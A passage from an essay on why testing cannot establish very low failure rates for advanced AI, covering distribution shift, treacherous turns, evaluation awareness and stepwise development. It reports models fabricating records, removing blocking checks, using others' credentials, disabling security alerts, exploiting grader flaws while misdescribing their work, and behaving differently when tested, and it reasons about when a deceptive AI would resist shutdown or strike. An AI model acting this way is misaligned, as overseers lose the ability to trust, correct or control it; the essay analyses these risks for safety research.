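*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, puts the driving required at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what you want to show. It concludes that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Automotive Fleet quotes Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles by then, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

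Driverless taxis have since driven much farther than that, but mostly on public roads and with passengers inside, so the public took part in the test. This can be a sensible way to learn about a car, because one crash usually harms a few people and the company can then stop the fleet and investigate. It is a bad way to learn whether a superintelligence acts irrationally once in ten million decisions, if a single such episode could leave nobody able to investigate.

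### Looking for failures

All these figures apply when testers wait for failures to turn up at random. Testers can also try to provoke failures, as the researchers who attacked KataGo did.

Suppose people object to a plan halfway through in one out of every 100,000 uses of a system, and the system ignores them 1% of the time. It then fails in one use out of ten million. To rule out a higher rate by random testing, you would need about 30 million tests without a failure. If you test only cases where people object, 300 tests without a failure are enough to show that the system ignores them less than 1% of the time.

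This reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of 100,000, but you have to know which situation is dangerous and roughly how often it occurs. The 300 tests provide no evidence about failures in other situations. Structural engineers can put twice the expected load on a bridge and assume it will hold under less. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such measure of stress. It fails because of specific combinations of events that nobody thought were special.

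Finding a failure proves that it exists, but searchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places. They can't estimate a failure rate from an unsuccessful search unless they know what share of the dangerous situations it covered.

### Forecasting from near misses

A system may also show some warning signs before it fails. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that nearly always produces a harmless answer can very occasionally produce a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a request's chance of producing a particular bad behavior its *elicitation probability*. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests grows predictably with the size of the set.

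Suppose, for example, that the worst of 1,000 requests has a one in a million chance of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical. The worst of 10,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the worst of 100,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the worst of 100 million requests will have about a one in ten chance. The developer can therefore tell that a dangerous answer is likely once the model receives enough requests, even if it hasn't seen one yet.

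Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for several kinds of bad behavior, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, across up to three orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore test a million requests and forecast behavior over a billion. This improves on the rule of three, under which the developer would simply need more tests. But for the system with a billion uses a day, that forecast covers only the first day. A forecast for the first year would need about 365 million test requests.

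Such a forecast also assumes that real requests resemble the tested ones and that the developer has decided which behavior to look for. More importantly, it assumes that the danger rises gradually. A weak tendency to give dangerous answers probably shows up as a range of small probabilities. But if a flaw depends on a condition that no tested request meets, such as the system having the power to override everyone, the probabilities could stay close to zero throughout testing and then jump once the condition is met.

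### Several systems at once

Engineers can guard against one system's failure by running three and taking the majority answer. If each system is wrong once in a million decisions, and they fail independently, two or more will be wrong on the same decision only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli explain that engineers justify very low failure rates for hardware this way. Separate power supplies and boxes make it reasonable to assume that hardware components fail independently.

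Design mistakes are different, because people tend to find the same things difficult. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each of two programs fails on half the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails once in 2,000 inputs. Both fail together once in 4,000 inputs, a thousand times as often as the once in 4 million that would result if their failures were independent.

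Loosemore's swarm of weak constraints also depends on independence, as do proposals to have one AI check another. Both can still be worthwhile. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini describe, several versions together were more reliable than one, but much less reliable than if they had failed independently. To claim a failure rate of one in a billion, though, you would have to show that the systems almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli point out that this takes as much testing as showing that a single system almost never fails.

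### Proof and inspection

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those that nobody would think to test. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do and then prove that the program does it. The proof may contain an error, but proof-checking software can make this much less likely. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and Littlewood and Strigini were more worried that this description may not match reality. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

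Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is manageable only if engineers design the system to suit it. Developers don't design language models that way, and nobody can write down what it would mean for one to be sensible about human happiness. In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a former employee of an engineering firm imagines telling an AI as capable as the best humans to found and run an innovative company. The essayist answers "No way" to whether we could understand exactly what that AI should do in every situation we care about, as reliability engineering requires.

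Engineers may still be able to prove something about a small, simple device around the AI, such as that a controller will never let a drug pump exceed a certain dose, whatever command it receives. This would prevent an overdose from that pump without anyone having to understand the AI, but it wouldn't stop the AI from persuading a nurse to use a different pump.

Researchers are also trying to read a model's reasoning from the activity inside its network. In principle, this could reveal a flaw before it has ever caused a failure, which few other methods can do. It works only if the flaw leaves a trace that researchers can recognise. A network that has learned to ignore objections in one unusual situation may show nothing odd until it is in that situation. Finding a suspicious pattern is good evidence of a problem, but finding none is weak evidence of safety until researchers know how often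 their tools miss flaws. They can estimate this by planting flaws in a model and having a colleague look for them, although naturally occurring flaws may be harder to spot.

### Safety cases

In many industries, developers gather evidence of all these kinds into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators examine its claims, the evidence for each one and the assumptions that connect them, as well as checking that the developers followed the approved steps. AI developers have begun to use safety cases too.

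People who write a safety case have to say what they are relying on, so others can attack the weakest part. But combining evidence strengthens the case less than you might hope. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product that had both a successful development process and a long test without failures. They concluded that you should be more confident than if you had only one, but not dramatically more.

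The argument in a safety case could also be wrong. Suppose the safety case gives a failure rate of one in a billion decisions, and you are 95% sure that its reasoning is sound. If it isn't, the system might fail once in 10,000 decisions. Your overall estimate should be about 0.05 × 1/10,000, or one failure in 200,000 decisions. This is 5,000 times worse than the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong. To get near one in a billion, you would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the argument contained no serious mistake. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wanted engineers to emphasize this kind of doubt much more and to express it as a probability.

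Engineers can also combine safeguards so that no single system has to be that reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear power in the early 1990s, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If a plant needed greater reliability, they had to provide separate safety mechanisms. An AI company could likewise assume that its system will sometimes act irrationally, and limit what the system can do alone.

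Nobody would then have to measure a failure rate of one in a billion. However, this approach assumes that the safety mechanisms work independently of the system they guard. A machine that was irrational about only one subject, and brilliant at everything else, might study its safety mechanisms and look for ways around them, which a reactor doesn't do with its emergency shutdown system.

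## When a system in use differs from the system that was tested

The rule of three applies only if a system meets the same mix of situations in use as in testing, and behaves the same way in both. These conditions can fail if the world changes, if developers make the system more capable, or if the system recognizes a test and behaves differently than it would in real work.

### New situations

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system meets in training or testing and those it meets in use. Suppose an AI system processes payments, and its only flaw is that it mishandles one in ten requests to cancel a payment to a bank that has just collapsed. The developer tests it in a calm year, when only one in a million requests is of this kind, so the system fails about once in ten million tests. It will probably pass all 3 million tests that the developer needs to claim,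 correctly for a calm year, that its failure rate is below one in a million.

Then several banks collapse at once, and requests of this kind rise to one in a hundred, so the system now fails once in every thousand requests. If it handles a billion requests a day, it makes a million mistakes a day, although the system itself has not changed.

A failure rate is an average over different kinds of situation, weighted by how common each kind is:

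failure rate = Σ (share of situations of kind *i*) × (failure rate in kind *i*)

A distribution shift changes how common each kind of situation is. If no kind of situation is more than *R* times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *R* times the rate in the tests. In the banking example, *R* is 10,000. To show that the system would fail less than once in a million requests during the crisis, the developer would need about 30 billion tests without a failure, instead of 3 million. If the tests leave out a kind of situation that occurs in use, *R* has no upper limit, and no number of tests without a failure is enough.

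Developers rarely know *R*. It can grow when a system does well, because people start trusting it with stranger and harder work than anyone tested it on. Opponents can also raise it deliberately, as the people who beat KataGo did.

But a flaw that is common in use soon becomes obvious. The payment system would make about five mistakes in the first 5,000 requests of the crisis, with less than a 1% chance of making none. The developer could then stop it and train it on requests of this kind. This is a good way to fix a payment system, as long as people can survive and undo the first few mistakes.

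### Greater capability

A more capable system meets new situations partly because it can create them. In a comment on Bensinger's 2013 reply to Loosemore, Yudkowsky said he was greatly concerned that so many flawed designs would appear to work while the AI was below human level. One of his examples was an AI that people reward by pressing a button when it behaves morally. This would work well as long as the AI couldn't outwit them. When it was nearly as clever as they were, it would have a reason to claim that the button had made it moral, as they had hoped. Once it was far cleverer, it would turn all available matter into reward-button circuitry.

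Bostrom called this kind of change a *treacherous turn* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes three stages that an AI with slightly wrong values passes through. At first it can only do simple tasks, and its values and ours lead to the same actions. Later it realizes that its values differ from ours, that we would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on them, and that it can pretend to share ours. Finally it becomes strong enough to stop us from reprogramming it or shutting it down, and it pursues its own values openly.

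Ben Goertzel, who works on building general AI, thought the second stage was unlikely to succeed. In a 2015 essay for the IEET, partly inspired by Loosemore, he argued that it would be much easier for a machine with little computing power to spare to acquire human values than to fake them. He reasoned that lies quickly get complicated, and that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. Goertzel's later paper, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, concedes that this is "far from definitively proven".

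Goertzel's essay also quotes Loosemore's comic version of the development argument. In it, a programmer tells the young machine to put a red block on a green one, and it writes a sonnet. The machine agrees that sonnets have nothing to do with blocks, but says its planner chose the sonnet anyway.

Goertzel's view is that an AI that lacks desirable values will stumble into revealing this before it can deceive anyone about it. He hadn't named this view, so Baum and colleagues called it the *sordid stumble*.

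The two views assume that abilities arrive in a different order. For a treacherous turn, the machine must understand what its makers would object to, and become good enough at hiding it, before it does anything that gives it away. For a sordid stumble, it must act on its bad values before it knows that anyone will object, or before it can hide what it is doing. Baum and colleagues point out that whether a deception succeeds depends on how closely people are looking as well as on the liar's skill.

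Language models don't fit Goertzel's picture very well. They learn from text what lying is and what people disapprove of before they do any work for anyone. Developers also let them reason at length before answering, so they may have the spare computing power that he assumed a young machine would lack. And a machine can mislead people without first going through a stage of telling bad lies. GPT-4o, for example, flattered its users without needing a secret plan.

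But OpenAI's auditing agents, which use a lot of computing power, still catch models misbehaving. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. These look more like lapses than parts of a long-term plan, although audits tend to miss misbehavior that is better hidden.

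Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review with the same main title as Bostrom's book, accepted that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to expect one. He suggested using simulations and experiments on systems below human level to learn which conditions lead to treacherous turns. It would be useful evidence if such a system turned on its makers in an experiment, but a system that doesn't may have good values or may not yet be clever enough to see what it could gain.

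The disagreement makes a large difference to estimates of risk. Baum and colleagues model the chance of catastrophe as the product of six probabilities, one of which is the chance that people fail to contain the AI. To use invented figures, if the other five multiply to 0.3, a 90% chance that containment fails gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, while a 10% chance gives 3%. People who can recognize a bad AI early have a much better chance of containing it.

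### Concealment and lapses

A treacherous turn wouldn't be irrational. The machine has a goal and waits until it can achieve it, like a more patient version of Bensinger's genie. If Bostrom is right, a superintelligence could behave very badly after years of good conduct without being "dumb" in Loosemore's sense.

A machine with a wrong goal may also have nothing to hide. Bostrom considered an AI that becomes clever enough to achieve its goal in entirely new ways, which people like much less than the old ones. Yudkowsky's smiley machine could be an example.

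LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* distinguishes Bostrom's idea from a *sharp left turn*, in which a system's abilities carry over to many new areas but whatever kept it well behaved does not. This could happen even to a system that has the right goal and tries to preserve it. Suppose the system treats an objection as an obstacle in one decision out of a million. As an office assistant, it will occasionally send an email that somebody asked it to hold back. If it runs a power grid, the same lapse could black out a city. If the lapse only affects decisions about whether to overrule everyone on Earth, there will be no earlier cases for people to notice.

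You can't detect either problem by asking the machine whether it would abuse great power. A treacherous machine will lie and say no, and a machine with an undiscovered lapse will say no because it sincerely believes it, like a politician who takes office intending to stay honest. Reading the network's internal activity is more likely to reveal a concealed plan, which the machine has to represent somewhere, than a lapse that hasn't happened yet. But a lapse is easier to deal with afterwards, because a machine with the right goal will usually help repair the damage.

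### Recognizing a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it, which may change its behavior. People drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, but the examiner knows this and can allow for it. Nobody is yet sure how much to adjust the test results of AI systems for this effect, or even in which direction.

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. When it thinks a situation is real, it misbehaves 1% of the time. Its failure rate in tests will be 0.1%. If it mistakes 10% of its real work for tests, its failure rate in use will be 0.9%, nine times as high. Running more tests would only give the developer a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate.

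Some models have noticed that they were being tested. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being in a test during an information-retrieval task in 2024, and researchers later found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often work out exactly what an alignment test was for. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

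Models' answers don't always show when they have recognized a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models that anyone can download. They built a simple detector from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. Given a model's internal activity on a real conversation and on a question from an honesty test, the detector could tell which was which more than 70% of the time at the best point in each network. Yet a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of the models' answers.

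The prompts that the detector rated most test-like were also almost unrelated to the ones where a model talked about being in a test. A developer who only reads what a model writes could therefore miss many cases where the model recognizes a test. But questions from an honesty test differ from ordinary conversation in other ways, and the detector may have responded partly to those differences. The study also doesn't show that recognizing a test made the six models behave any better or worse.

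Heidari and colleagues examined two of the models at several stages of training. The distinction was already present after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and it became clearer when developers trained the model to follow instructions. Developers did not have to train for it specifically. Heidari and colleagues also mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a judgment on a leading model because the model's output referred to being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

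The newest models recognize tests more often. For its November 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic had a judge model score transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the model's internal activity seemed to connect awareness of being tested with a concrete choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company's wording makes these figures hard to interpret, and that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much.

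In a small experiment, an outside researcher put Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, in an artificial environment that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was also told at the start that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring its behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work, and *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls them very tentative.

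Fable 5.2 had an average cheating rate of about 10% on a larger set of tests of this kind, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But when peralice gave it a more ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, it exploited them. It also misdescribed some of its solutions in ways that made them look honest. At first peralice believed the model and suspected that the automatic graders had made a mistake, but closer inspection exposed the concealment the same week. The concealment did briefly fool a human reader, which counts a little against the sordid stumble.

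Google's Gemini 4 Argon is also much better at recognizing tests than its predecessors. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi concluded from Google's safety report that the effect on the model's behavior was unclear, with evidence in both directions. In one passage thezvi quotes, the model rightly decides not to hijack a piece of software, but its reason, that it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper, is not very reassuring.

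Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study comparing six models' behavior on a safety test called "Respect warnings" with their behavior in similar situations from anonymized records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. Statements that they were being tested appeared in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

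The models' success rate varied with their guesses about the test's purpose. Infobae reports that they succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings. When they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, a developer who relied on this test would have concluded that the models were more careless than they were.

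OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at recognizing tests, so a new model may recognize a test that the previous one did not. Developers can make their tests more realistic, but they have to keep doing it, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better than they are at spotting the unrealistic details they had missed.

### Small steps and a single critical attempt

Optimists can accept nearly all of this and still expect things to go well. They expect developers to reach superintelligence through a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. Developers test each model, release it to a few people, then to many, and watch what happens. When a model fails in use, they learn which situations their tests left out and add those situations to the next model's training and tests. If a new model is much worse, they can go back to the old one. Optimists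 therefore expect that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, earlier models will have made most of the mistakes it could make, on a scale that people could survive.

In an essay for the IEET, Goertzel applies the same idea to machines that improve themselves. A machine with human-like values would study each change before making it, and have a way to undo changes that turned out badly. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepts that AI presents problems nobody can solve yet, but distinguishes those we can rationally expect to solve from those we can't. If developers have already solved a long series of similar problems, it is more reasonable to expect them to solve the next one.

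There is some evidence that this process works. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and it treated the instruction as covering monitoring notifications. This closely resembles the nanny's mistake, but on a scale where people could notice it and learn from it. Independent tests by the startup Gray Swan also suggest that developers can reduce a known problem. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring, instead of doing the task, 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Part of the difference could be that better models recognize such tests, as Fable 5.2 may have done.

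Optimists can add that a treacherous machine might do better to strike early than to wait, because developers replace their models often. Suppose there is an even chance each year that they will retrain the machine and give it a different goal. If it waits three years, it has only a 12.5% chance of still having its present goal. Even if it would then be certain to win, it would do better to strike today with a 20% chance of success. An early strike would probably fail and expose the machine's treachery, but the 20% chance that it succeeds makes this only moderately comforting.

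In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the stepwise argument. They argue that however many systems people test and correct, one will be the first that is able to overpower its makers, who can't test beforehand how it will act once it has that ability. A test that gives the system no real chance to take over differs from real use in the way that matters most. If a test does give it a real chance and the system takes over, nobody will be able to improve the next version.

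Making the steps smaller doesn't remove this problem, because one of them still has to cross the line. Smaller steps help if the system's behavior changes gradually. A model that ignores objections once in a million decisions just below the line will probably do so about as often just above it, and its developers may have found the flaw by then. Smaller steps help much less if crossing the line itself changes the behavior, as with a machine that waits until it can win, or a lapse that affects only decisions about whether to overrule everyone.

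The line may also be less sharp than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Whether a system can overpower people depends on their defenses and on whether they have other AI systems of similar ability on their side. Goertzel expected open development to produce many AI systems that would have to coordinate with one another, though he admitted it was debatable whether this would prevent disasters better than a single project. Having many systems wouldn't help much if they all had the same flaw or preferred to coordinate against us.

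The optimists' case would be stronger if developers used tests of one model to predict how the next would behave in use, and their predictions kept coming true, especially after large jumps in ability. It would also be stronger if developers regularly went back to old models and found milder versions of the flaws they had discovered in new ones. Serious flaws with no earlier signs would support Yudkowsky and Soares, as would the discovery, made only by accident, that a model had hidden something for months.

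The models Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved better in use than in tests, but the results still show that tests can be a poor guide to behavior in use. Ability has mostly grown in modest steps, which can add up to an important change without anyone noticing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi describes the new model's results on biology tests as a modest improvement all around, but expects some future model to bring a step change and doubts that current methods will detect it in advance.

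A few badly wrong predictions would show that developers can't rely on the stepwise method, but no run of correct ones could prove that they can, because the run would always end before the first system able to overpower them. If you know only that *n* steps have all gone well, the chance that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After twenty successful steps, that leaves about a 5% chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the critical step is just like the earlier ones.
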